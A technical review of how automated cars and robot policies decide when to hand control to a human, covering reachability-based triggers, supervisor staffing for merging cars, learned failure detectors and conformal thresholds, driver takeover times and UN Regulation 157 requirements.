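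The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods, which passed bounds on the network to separate tools for the dynamics, often had large errors. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) still alternates between bounding the policy's output and propagating the dynamics, but it uses Taylor models for both, which can preserve how the output depends on the state. Another approach calculates several steps at once instead of starting each step from a new box of possible states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this symbolic reachability and calls the step-by-step method concrete reachability.

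### Other drivers

In traffic, the largest disturbance is what other people might do. If another car can brake or accelerate at 3 m/s², its possible positions span 27 metres after 3 seconds, 75 after 5 and 192 after 8. A trigger that allows for all these positions will fire constantly on a busy road.

*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) describes two common ways to limit this growth, which are to shorten the horizon or to assume that other drivers obey traffic law. Assuming lawful driving weakens the guarantee, because the car may still collide with someone but will not be at fault. *SanDRA* (2025) verifies an automated vehicle's decisions as it drives and plans a fallback manoeuvre alongside each one. Its guarantee also covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and vehicle models.

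### Remote supervisors for merging cars

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, use forward sets to decide when a remote human supervisor should take over an automated car that is joining a motorway. Their sets are simple enough to compute almost instantly. Each car's set is the stretch of road from its present position to the furthest point it could reach in time *t* at maximum acceleration:

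*d*(*t*) = *vt* + ½*at*²

The rule then finds *t*_sup, the shortest time within which both the automated car and a human-driven car on the motorway could reach the merge point. The supervisor takes control if *t*_sup is no longer than the time a person needs to take over safely, which Hickert and colleagues put at 5 to 8 seconds based on an earlier experiment.

Suppose the human-driven car is 150 metres from the merge point at 25 m/s, the automated one is 80 metres away at 15 m/s, and both can accelerate at 3 m/s². The automated car could reach the merge point in 3.9 seconds and the human-driven one in 4.7, so *t*_sup is 4.7 seconds and the supervisor is called under the rule. The call is reasonable, since at constant speeds the cars would arrive only 0.7 seconds apart.

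The rule would also call the supervisor if the automated car were 20 metres from the merge point. At constant speed it would merge after 1.3 seconds, with the human driver still 117 metres behind. But *t*_sup would remain 4.7 seconds, because the forward set includes the automated car stopping and waiting at the merge point. Lengthening the window from 5 to 8 seconds makes the rule react to cars almost twice as far away, because the distance the human-driven car could cover rises from 162.5 to 296 metres.

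As with any horizon, the supervisor gets less time than *t*_sup. If the automated car in the first example holds its speed and can brake at 6 m/s², the supervisor has 4.1 seconds before the car must brake fully to stop short of the merge point. If the car accelerates at the highest rate the rule accounts for, the supervisor has 2.2 seconds.

To find out how many supervisors a fleet needs, Hickert and colleagues treat them as a shared pool. Calls arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each of the *k* supervisors can complete μ calls per unit of time on average. A merging car cannot wait, so if all the supervisors are busy, it merges unsupervised. With A = λ/μ, the average number of supervisors that would be busy if there were always enough, the share of calls that go unanswered is:

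P_k = (A^k / *k*!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^k / *k*!)

(Hickert and colleagues also require λ to be smaller than μ, but a queue without waiting does not need this condition.)

With 1,200 calls an hour lasting 30 seconds each, A is 10. Ten supervisors would then miss 21% of calls, and twenty would miss 0.2%. Missing fewer than one call in a million would take 29 supervisors. If the same traffic were split evenly among ten junctions with separate teams, each team would need ten supervisors to meet that standard, or 100 in all.

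More automated cars mean more merges to supervise, but they can also make merging easier. Hickert and colleagues compare three kinds of automated car. An unconnected car is as unpredictable to the merging car as a human driver. A connected car shares its planned movements, so its forward set shrinks from every position it could reach to the positions it plans to occupy. A cooperating car also slows down or speeds up to open a gap, which holds back the human drivers behind it.

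The effect appears in their figures for a 16-car ring road, where each human-driven car's forward set covers a tenth of the ring. The table applies those figures to cooperating cars in a network where 10,000 cars merge every hour. Its last two columns are upper limits.

| Automated cars out of 16 | Automated cars merging per hour | Share that need a supervisor | Calls per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
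| 5 | 3,125 | 57% | 1,785 |
| 10 | 6,250 | 24% | 1,485 |
| 15 | 9,375 | 3% | 298 |

As adoption rises, the number of merging automated cars triples, yet the number of calls falls by more than 80%, because there are fewer human drivers and more automated cars to hold them back. Each supervisor can therefore look after more cars. When 30% of cars are automated, a team that can answer 99.9999% of calls when automated cars cooperate can answer just over 90% when they don't. These results depend on assumptions about how human drivers bunch up behind a cooperating car, and they assume that cooperating cars always have time to make a gap.

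Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, tested the rule in more realistic traffic. They simulated 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties, using sensor counts from one weekday in August 2018 and a 5-second window. In Los Angeles County, the largest numbers of supervisors needed at any one time were:

| Who needs a supervisor | 25% automated | 50% automated | 75% automated |
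|---|---|---|---|
| Every automated car, for the whole trip | 5,067 | 10,181 | 15,329 |
| Every merging automated car | 38 | 60 | 82 |
| Only when the rule calls, unconnected cars | 32 | 48 | 67 |
| Only when the rule calls, connected cars | 29 | 41 | 49 |
| Only when the rule calls, cooperating cars | 25 | 36 | 38 |

The paper reports needing over 99% fewer supervisors than if each car had its own. Nearly all of that reduction comes from supervising cars only at merges, which assumes that they can handle the rest of the motorway without supervision. At 75% automation, the reachability rule by itself lowers the peak from 82 to 67.

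The simulation also supports a weaker version of the result about adoption. When the share of automated cars triples, the average number of busy supervisors rises from 8.1 to 24.2 if the cars are unconnected, but only from 7.0 to 12.0 if they cooperate. Each cooperating car therefore needs less supervision as the share grows, although the total still increases. Most of this benefit seems to come from sharing plans, since cars that are connected but do not cooperate need 13.0 supervisors on average at the highest share. Neither study estimates how many supervised merges would have ended in a crash without a supervisor, so the rule's false-alarm rate is unknown.

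## How do learned uncertainty estimates decide when to hand over?

Learned triggers don't need a model of the machine and its surroundings. A program learns from recordings of past runs to score each moment, and the score should rise when the machine's policy is likely to go wrong. This works even with inputs such as camera images, for which nobody can write down equations of motion. How well it works depends on what the score measures and how engineers choose the threshold for handing over.

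### Disagreement, distance and predicted success

A common score is disagreement within an ensemble, which is a set of copies of the policy. Hoque and colleagues train each copy on a different random sample of the same human demonstrations. Where demonstrations are plentiful, the copies learn much the same behaviour. In situations that the demonstrations never reached, nothing forces them to agree. If an action has *D* components, such as steering and acceleration, the score is the variance of each component across the copies, averaged over the components:

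novelty(*s*) = (1/*D*) × [ Var(*a*₁) + … + Var(*a*_D) ]

Suppose five copies of a driving policy choose the same steering angle but propose accelerations of −1, −1, −0.5, 0 and 0, on a scale from −1 (full braking) to +1 (full acceleration). The variance is 0 for steering and 0.2 for acceleration, so the novelty, which is the average of the two, is 0.1. A trigger with a threshold of 0.05 fires.

A program can also directly measure how far a situation is from the training data. Two pictures of the same scene can differ in thousands of pixels, which makes raw camera images hard to compare, so programs tend to compare a neural network's internal vectors for each scene instead. The score might be the average distance to the few nearest vectors from past successes. If the recordings include failures, the program can subtract the distance to the nearest of those, so the score is higher when a situation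 looks more like past failures than past successes.

Disagreement and distance both measure how familiar a situation is. The risk score in ThriftyDAgger, the system by Hoque and colleagues, instead estimates how the task will end. A network learns a function Q, the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal if the present policy continues, and the risk is 1 − Q. The training rule is:

Q(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *s* is a goal state, and otherwise γ × Q(*s*′, π(*s*′))

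Here *s*′ is the next state, π(*s*′) is the action the policy would choose there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The rule resembles the recursion for the policy-conditioned value Vπ, but it uses recorded steps to estimate the chance of success, whereas reachability analysis computes a worst case.

Discounting raises the estimated risk when a robot still has many steps to go, even if nothing is wrong. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to finish in 50 steps has a Q of about 0.61 and so a risk of 0.39. Hoque and colleagues accept some inaccuracy because Q only has to separate risky states from the rest.

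### Too little data, or several good actions

A policy's actions can vary for a harmless reason. If there are two good ways around an obstacle, a policy that sometimes goes left and sometimes right may be perfectly reliable. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, separate this from a lack of data with a standard formula:

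total variance = average of Var(*a* | θ) + variance of Mean(*a* | θ)

Here θ is the weights of one copy of the policy, and the average and variance on the right are over all the copies that the training data would support. The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, is how much each copy's own actions vary, averaged over the copies. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is how much the copies' average actions differ from one another, and more data can reduce it.

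Let −1 mean steering left around the obstacle and +1 steering right. If every copy goes left or right half the time each, its actions have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so all the variance is in the first term. If half the copies always go left and the other half always go right, all the variance is in the second term. The total is 1 in both cases, so a program that draws a single action from each copy cannot distinguish between them. Epistemic uncertainty also does not always mean danger, since every copy in this example gets around the obstacle.

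Lee and Har compared the two kinds of variance on a large robot policy that turns random noise into a movement plan. To measure the first kind, they kept the weights fixed and generated five plans from different noise. To measure the second, they kept the noise fixed and used the original weights plus four slightly altered versions, because training several copies of such a large model would take a lot of compute. They judged each score by the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which would be 50% for guessing.

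In simulated tasks with objects moved from their usual places, altering the weights did better each time, with results of 96% against 94% on tasks about spatial relations, 89% against 85% on tasks with varied goals, and 64% against 48% on tasks with varied objects. The policy completed only 21% of the runs with varied objects, so both scores were least informative where help was needed most.

### Gates and a budget

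Research on DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") turned these scores into takeover triggers. In DAgger, a robot acts, an expert corrects it, and the robot learns again from the enlarged set of examples. EnsembleDAgger, which Menda and colleagues published in 2019, uses variance within an ensemble to decide when to call the expert. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, added the risk score as a second trigger. The risk score affects the decision only in familiar states, because the novelty score already triggers a takeover in unfamiliar ones. Hoque and colleagues chose this design because a learned risk estimate can be trusted only near the data it comes from.

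Earlier methods required engineers to tune such thresholds by hand. In ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor instead sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, the program sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited lie above it. The two gates together would therefore have triggered a request for help in 1% to 2% of those states. The robot regains control only when its risk falls below the median risk of the states it has visited.

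A budget makes the supervisor's workload predictable, but its thresholds depend on how risky a state is compared with the robot's other states. With a 1% budget, an excellent robot still hands over its riskiest 1% of states, while a poor one may need help in far more than 1%. Whoever sets the budget is therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how many failures to tolerate.

Hoque and colleagues tested the system with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best algorithm, performance was 58% higher on the concentration task and 80% higher for the robots. Participants also had fewer interruptions and reported less mental load and frustration. The sample is small, but few studies of learned triggers measure the effect on a human supervisor.

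### A missed turn and a needless call

A trigger based on ensemble disagreement can fail to call for help when a person would step in, or call when no help is needed. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show both errors in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In one run, the car in front suddenly turned right and the expert judged that the learner needed help, but the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold for a call. In another, the variance triggered a call at a curve that a more practised learner could handle. These two runs are selected examples, so they do not show how common the errors are.

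Cai and colleagues replace disagreement with a network trained to imitate the expert's decision to intervene. The network gives a score of −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to the learner's action in the same state if the two differ by more than a set tolerance. A second training rule passes these scores back to earlier moments, so states leading up to a mistake also score high. The learner calls for help when its score is in the top 5% of those from its own past driving.

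They then gave each method 2,000 steps of an expert's time and measured how often the trained learner reached its destination when driving alone:

| Method | Who decides when the expert acts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Nobody, the expert only demonstrates | 0.33 |
| HG-DAgger | The expert | 0.61 |
| EnsembleDAgger | The learner, from disagreement | 0.60 |
| ThriftyDAgger | The learner, from novelty and risk | 0.58 |
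| Cai and colleagues' method | The learner, from the imitated decision | 0.82 |
| The expert driving alone | | 0.84 |

For HG-DAgger, the 2,000 steps include the time the expert spends watching. When Cai and colleagues removed the rule that passes scores back to earlier steps, their method's success rate fell to 0.57, no better than the uncertainty methods. The method's advantage in this test therefore depends on anticipating mistakes.

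The experiment measures which interventions teach a learner most, which differs slightly from measuring which trigger catches the most failures. The experts were neural networks, and Cai and colleagues ran no study with human supervisors. Unlike a person, a network can supply a correct action instantly in any state, and it doesn't tire of false alarms.

The difference between the learner's action and the expert's doesn't always show how serious a mistake is, as Hoque and colleagues pointed out in 2021. A large difference may be harmless while a robot's gripper moves through empty space, and a small one may ruin a grasp. The learned rule also counts it as a mistake if the expert steers left around an obstacle and the learner steers right, even if both routes are safe.

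### Asking about meaning, not motion

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compare actions by their results. Their robot draws ten plans from its policy. A network called a world model predicts the result of each plan, and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes each result in a sentence. The program merges descriptions that mean the same thing, so ten different ways of putting a cup in the left-hand bin count as one option.

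A vision-language model then estimates how likely each option is to be what the user wants. One of the options is always "none of the above". The program keeps every option whose probability passes a threshold, and what it does next depends on what remains:

- If a single plan remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, the robot asks the user a question, such as which bin to use.
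- If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take control.

The vision-language model was overconfident when asked directly. For example, if a user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand and all ten plans use the right-hand hole, the model tends to accept that option and overlook the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list the user's possible intentions, with a probability for each, and then judge the plans separately under each intention.

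In tests on a real robot arm, people had to control the robot for 6% of the steps in a cup-moving task, compared with 16% with EnsembleDAgger. In a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, they controlled it for 5% of the steps, compared with 26%. When a person watched constantly and chose when to step in, they intervened in 10% of the steps in the first task and 6% in the second. The comparison slightly favours the new method because each question to the user counts as only one step. The method also relies on accurate predictions, so if the world model wrongly predicts that a grasp will succeed, the robot may proceed with confidence.

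### Reading failure from inside the policy

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones. A detector that only flags novelty suits them poorly, because they are meant to attempt unfamiliar tasks.

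Gu and colleagues found that when one of these models was failing, its internal vectors moved into much the same region whatever the task. They trained a small network to recognise that region from successful and failed runs of several tasks. They then compared it with other signals in four combinations of model and simulator, using the same measure as Lee and Har, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Signal | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
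|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its output | 56% | 62% |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 71% | 71% |
| Distance to past successes and failures | 81% | 74% |
| Gu and colleagues' detector | 81% | 78% |

(The first row covers only the two models that produce actions as a series of discrete symbols, much as a language model produces words.)

The distance score performs as well as the trained detector on familiar tasks, but its performance drops more on new ones. Gu and colleagues timed two models and found that sampling ten actions also slowed one by a factor of 1.5 and the other by 2.2. Their own detector added less than a millisecond per decision.

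Training on failures helps partly because a policy can fail without showing any uncertainty. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) watched the failed runs of three models, including π0, which often kept trying the same unsuccessful grasp. Its successive plans therefore looked consistent while it made no progress. A detector that learned only from signs of trouble in the planned movements, such as inconsistency, freezing and wild swings, scored 30% for π0 on new tasks. This was worse than guessing, because the detector tended to rate successful runs as more suspicious than failed ones. The same detector scored 74% for a related model, π0-FAST, which more often failed by swinging about.

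Ma and colleagues also changed the labels. Gu and colleagues had marked every moment of a failed run as failure, including the normal beginning. *FailureSpot* starts from the movement signals, then adds human labels of when things went wrong for a small share of the training runs. For π0 on new tasks, this raised the score from 68% to 82%. For a third model, OpenVLA, it made almost no difference (56% against 57%). An improvement on one robot policy may therefore not carry over to another.

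### What a conformal threshold guarantees

An uncertainty score of 0.7 means little by itself, so engineers need a way to choose the threshold for handing over. Conformal prediction sets it by ranking scores from recorded examples. Suppose a robot has completed 99 successful runs. The engineer takes the highest score from each run, sorts the 99 results, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest.

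If a new successful run is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is no higher than the threshold in 95 cases out of 100, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. For *N* recorded runs and an allowed error rate ε, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of their highest scores, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. Each run counts only once, with its highest score, so the 5% rate applies to a whole run however many times the trigger checks.

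The argument works even if the score is poor. This is its main attraction and also its main limitation, because a threshold set from successful runs does not limit how many failures are missed. A score made of random numbers would also meet the 5% limit on false alarms in successful runs, but it would trigger on only 5% of failed runs and miss the other 95%.

Gu and colleagues, Lee and Har, and Ma and colleagues all set their thresholds from successful runs. Some let the threshold vary during a run, since scores may rise during a difficult stage even when the run succeeds. Successful runs are easy to collect and nothing gets broken, but guaranteeing a very low false-alarm rate requires many of them. The smallest rate that *N* runs can guarantee is 1/(*N* + 1), so a limit of 0.1% takes at least 999 successful runs. The car that fails on 1 trip in 1,000 would need roughly that limit for half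 its alarms to be necessary.

### Calibrating on failures

To limit missed failures, the engineer applies the same argument to failed runs, taking the highest score from each and setting the threshold at the lowest of these. The trigger would then have caught every recorded failure. A new failure of the same kind has a probability of 1/(*N* + 1) of scoring below all *N* recorded failures and being missed. Keeping this probability to 5% therefore requires at least 19 recorded failures. Collecting them takes about 190 runs if the robot fails in 1 run out of 10, and about 19,000 if it fails in 1 out of 1,000.

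Even then, the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 failures the engineer might have recorded. For about one set in seven, the true rate of missed failures is above 10%. With 99 recorded runs and a 5% limit, the rate exceeds 10% for only about one set in forty.

The two limits can also conflict. With enough successful and failed runs, an engineer can calculate one threshold that keeps false alarms at 5% and another that keeps missed failures at 5%. If the second is lower than the first, no threshold meets both limits, and the engineer has to improve the score or loosen a limit.

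In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) calibrate an alarm on states that people have marked as unsafe. A person watches the robot, possibly in simulation, and stops the run as soon as it looks unsafe. The alarm fires whenever the robot comes within a certain distance of any marked state.

To choose that distance, the program measures how far each marked state is from its nearest marked neighbour. With 25 marked states and an allowed miss rate of 20%, it takes the 21st smallest of these distances. Feldman and colleagues prove that this works without setting aside some failures for calibration, which matters when there are so few failures.

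They tested those settings on a simulated quadcopter that did not know where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of its demonstration flights. Under the guarantee, at most 0.2 × 0.52, or about 10%, of all flights should become unsafe without a warning. The quadcopter had no collisions in 50 test flights with the alarm, but the alarm fired often because the policy was so poor.

This method doesn't limit false alarms, so Feldman and colleagues reduce them by also using safe flights. Their preferred score is the distance to the nearest unsafe state minus the distance to the nearest safe one. They also tested a pure novelty detector, which used only the distance from safe states. It met the same limit on missed failures but raised many more false alarms, because new flights often started far from any recorded safe flight.

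An alarm at the marked state counts as a success, so the guarantee includes no lead time. If people marked the car in the earlier example as unsafe only when it could no longer avoid a crash, an alarm at that moment would still satisfy the guarantee. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest marking states early, either by stopping runs when a collision seems close or by going back several steps from the failure.

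### When the conditions or the policy change

All these guarantees require new runs to be of the same kind as the recorded ones. That is doubtful from the start when a detector monitors a robot attempting new tasks. Gu and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds on training tasks and then applied them to new ones.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested what happens on a real robot arm when the changes include clutter, different lighting, new objects and new tasks. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught and is at most 1. With π0, the detector by Gu and colleagues scored 0.41 on average over nine threshold settings. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. (That figure implies that well over half the runs failed, which makes constant alarms look better than they would in normal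 use.)

As a remedy, Rajaprakash and colleagues collect extra runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions, and use them for both training and calibration. This raised the score for π0 to 0.54, still below the score for constant alarms. For π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant alarms. They acknowledge that the extra runs do not restore the formal guarantee, and that the detector can still fail under changes unlike any in the collected runs.

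Retraining the policy has a similar effect even if the surroundings stay the same. A policy that has learned from its old mistakes will fail in other places, and the internal vectors that a detector reads may have changed too. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalibrate after each round of learning. If the threshold is based on failures, each new set of 19 failures takes more runs to collect as the policy improves.

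Handovers can also cause problems. If the engineer calibrated on uninterrupted runs and a person returns control halfway through a task, the robot may continue from a state that no recorded run contains.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, recalibrate while the robot is working. Their program puts an interval around each action the robot proposes and checks it whenever the expert acts. If the expert's action lies outside the interval, the interval widens, and otherwise it shrinks slightly. The robot calls for help when the interval becomes too wide. The rule for the half-width *q*, which applies only at steps where the expert acts, is:

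new *q* = old *q* + (γ/*p*) × (err − α)

Here err is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, and α is the share of misses the designer allows. The step size γ controls how quickly the interval adapts. Dividing it by *p*, the probability of seeing the expert's action at that step, gives rare observations more weight. If α is 0.1 and γ/*p* is 0.1, each miss widens the interval by 0.09 on either side and each hit narrows it by 0.01. The width therefore settles when there are nine hits for every miss.

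This rule keeps the miss rate near α over the long run, even if conditions change, but it guarantees nothing about a single run. A "miss" here is an expert action outside the interval, which does not necessarily mean that the robot was about to fail. The designers also still have to tune by hand the interval width at which the robot calls for help.

In a simulated task, the expert suddenly wanted a cup in a different place. With the new method, the expert went from intervening about 20% of the time to about 60%, while with EnsembleDAgger the rate stayed near 30%. An ensemble is unlikely to detect such a change, because the scene looks the same as before and all its copies learned the old goal. When Zhao and colleagues instead changed the robot's starting position, the two methods performed about equally well.

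Online recalibration also needs expert actions that the robot did not request. In these experiments, the simulated expert intervened without a request 20% of the time. If nobody intervenes and the trigger does not fire, the program receives no new information, and the interval keeps its old width no matter how much the situation has changed.

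## How early must a trigger fire for a person to take over in time?

At the boundary of the safe set, only the best possible response, started immediately, is certain to prevent failure. A trigger that calls a person must therefore fire before the system reaches that boundary, and how long before depends mainly on the person's response time.

### Moving the boundary back

Suppose the person needs τ seconds. Until then the machine stays in control, and when the delay ends the system must be in a state that the person can still save. The calculation starts from the ordinary value function, V₀ = V, and works backwards through the delay one time step at a time:

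Vₖ₊₁(*s*) = min{ *l*(*s*), min over *a*, min over *w*, of Vₖ(*s*′) }

Unlike the recursion for V, this one also takes the minimum over the machine's actions, so it treats them as a second disturbance during the delay. After enough steps to cover τ seconds, a negative value means that a call made in that state may come too late.

Forward reachable sets give the same boundary. The trigger has to fire if the system could enter the failure set during the delay, or could be outside the safe set when the delay ends. Designers who know what the machine will do during the delay can compute the boundary from that action instead of the worst one, which makes it less conservative.

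For the car that holds its speed, the new boundary is at *d* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*). With 6 m/s² of braking and no disturbance, full braking from 20 m/s has to begin 33.3 metres from the obstacle. If the driver takes 6 seconds to respond and then brakes fully, the call has to come much earlier:

| What the car does for 6 seconds | Distance covered | Speed at the end | Braking distance | Call needed at |
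|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows at 2 m/s² | 84 m | 8 m/s | 5.3 m | 89.3 m |
| Holds its speed | 120 m | 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 153.3 m |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² | 156 m | 32 m/s | 85.3 m | 241.3 m |

The assumed delay affects this calculation more than any other assumption. The car needs 6.7 more metres if a disturbance cancels 1 m/s² of braking, and 16.7 more if the driver brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 6. One more second of delay adds 20 metres if the car holds its speed and 44 if it accelerates.

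The first row of the table suggests that letting the machine slow down while it waits would be a simple remedy. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes a handover in which the system issues its request and begins to decelerate.

A fixed threshold on V is a poor substitute for the delayed boundary, because V for the car is in metres. A margin of 120 metres gives the driver 12 seconds at 10 m/s, 6 seconds at 20 m/s and 4 seconds at 30 m/s.

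### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest meta-analysis of takeover time. It covers 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the start of a visible hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

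Some experiments compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

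The figures for closed eyes and for the type of request each come from five or fewer studies. At 20 m/s, a car travels about 27 metres further before a driver holding a phone takes over. Because practice shortens takeover times, the averages may be too low for a driver on the road, who may not have taken over for months.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. The group that averaged 19.79 seconds had a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers with 3 seconds until the hazard took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. The drivers with 7 seconds used almost half of the extra four seconds before touching the controls, so firing the trigger four seconds earlier will probably add less than four seconds of human driving.

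A trigger timed for the average driver would fire too late for slower ones. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower average takeover times also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), and Liang and colleagues report that the distributions have a long tail of slow drivers. Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers, talking on the phone in heavy traffic, took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If those times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times, about 5% of such drivers need more than 6 seconds and about 1% need more than 7.5. Martens and Zhang, two researchers from the meta-analysis, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions happen among these outliers.

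Figures from real cars are lower. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. People supervising a test car are presumably watching the road, so this average is weak evidence about people who have been told they don't have to.

### Touching the controls and being in control

A driver who has pressed the brake may still not know what is in the next lane. According to a summary by NRSO, a road-safety observatory in Athens, Sekadakis and Yannis's meta-analysis of 51 studies found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration and more weaving within the lane. Urgent situations could cause both the faster takeovers and the rougher driving, but a fast takeover is still no proof of a good one. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Wang, Li and colleagues,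 2024) cites earlier findings that people need 7 to 9 seconds to recover their driving ability.

Liang and colleagues therefore split the time budget, which runs from the request until the car reaches the hazard or the system's limit at its present speed, into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time a person has, after first touching the controls, to understand the situation and complete the manoeuvre. In the studies reviewed, researchers recommended total budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The buffer made up most of the budget, averaging 6.00 seconds against an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

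These recommendations may be too low. In eight of the eleven studies, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one, so they did not test whether even more time would help. Budgets can also be too long. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time and then get worse, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

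A time budget, like a horizon, has to cover the braking as well as the driver's response. Of the 7 seconds common in these experiments, a driver who can only brake has 5.3 left to respond at 20 m/s, and only 4.2 at 120 km/h. The 6-second delay in the car example would be too long at either speed, though it is within the 5 to 8 seconds that Hickert and colleagues allowed their remote supervisors.

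### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 came into force in January 2021. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. The maximum speed rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

When the system reaches its limits, it must issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to take over, and switch off whatever the driver was watching on the car's own displays. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, it aims to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s².

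If the car holds its speed while it waits, those figures add up to 250 metres at 20 m/s and about 520 metres at 130 km/h. The system can give that much warning of a motorway exit on the map, but not of a load that has just fallen from a lorry. The regulation therefore makes the system responsible for every situation while it is active, including failures. The system must monitor the last moment at which it can brake in time, and the transition demand comes earlier because the person may not respond.

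UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157, which would still apply to other lane-keeping systems.

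### Why uncertainty scores have no clock

Dividing the car's V by its speed gives the time left before full braking must begin. A novelty score can't be converted into a time this way, because no equation connects it to the moment of failure. On the confetti-covered street, a driver travelling at 5 m/s and 80 metres from an obstacle has 15.6 seconds, while one travelling at 20 m/s and 50 metres away has 0.8 seconds. The confetti looks equally strange in both cases, so a detector that scores only the camera image may give both the same score.

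Engineers therefore have to measure lead time on recorded failures. For each failed run, they subtract the time when the score first crossed its threshold from the time when the last chance to prevent the failure passed. The useful result is the share of all failures in which this difference was at least τ. The average lead time over detected failures is misleading because it leaves out missed failures and lets a few very early alarms offset many late ones.

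The last moment when a person could take over and prevent a failure is hard to locate without a simulator like the one Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used. On a real robot, researchers may know only when the failure happened, and measuring up to that point overstates the lead time.

Conformal calibration can account for the takeover delay, τ. For each failed run, the engineer takes the highest score up to τ seconds before the last chance to prevent the failure, and sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores. Calibration without the delay uses the highest score in the whole run. With 19 recorded failures, including the delay gives a new failure of the same kind a 95% probability of triggering an alarm at least τ seconds before the last chance to prevent it.

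Firing earlier causes more false alarms, sometimes far more. If one of the 19 failures was a pedestrian who stepped out 2 seconds before the crash, the scene was still ordinary traffic 6 seconds before the last chance to avoid it. Catching that failure lowers the threshold to the level of ordinary traffic, so the alarm fires almost all the time. No threshold helps with failures that develop faster than a person can respond, so the fallback for those has to be automatic.

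### When a switch is worth its cost

A trigger must fire early enough, but each handover also takes attention and carries risk. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* includes these as costs in the decision. Let Δ be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control instead of the person. A person who tries to take over unasked incurs a switching cost *h* and succeeds with probability *p*, so the attempt is worthwhile if *p*Δ is greater than *h*. If the machine requests the handover, the switch is certain but adds a further cost *a*, so it is worthwhile if Δ is greater than *h* + *a*.

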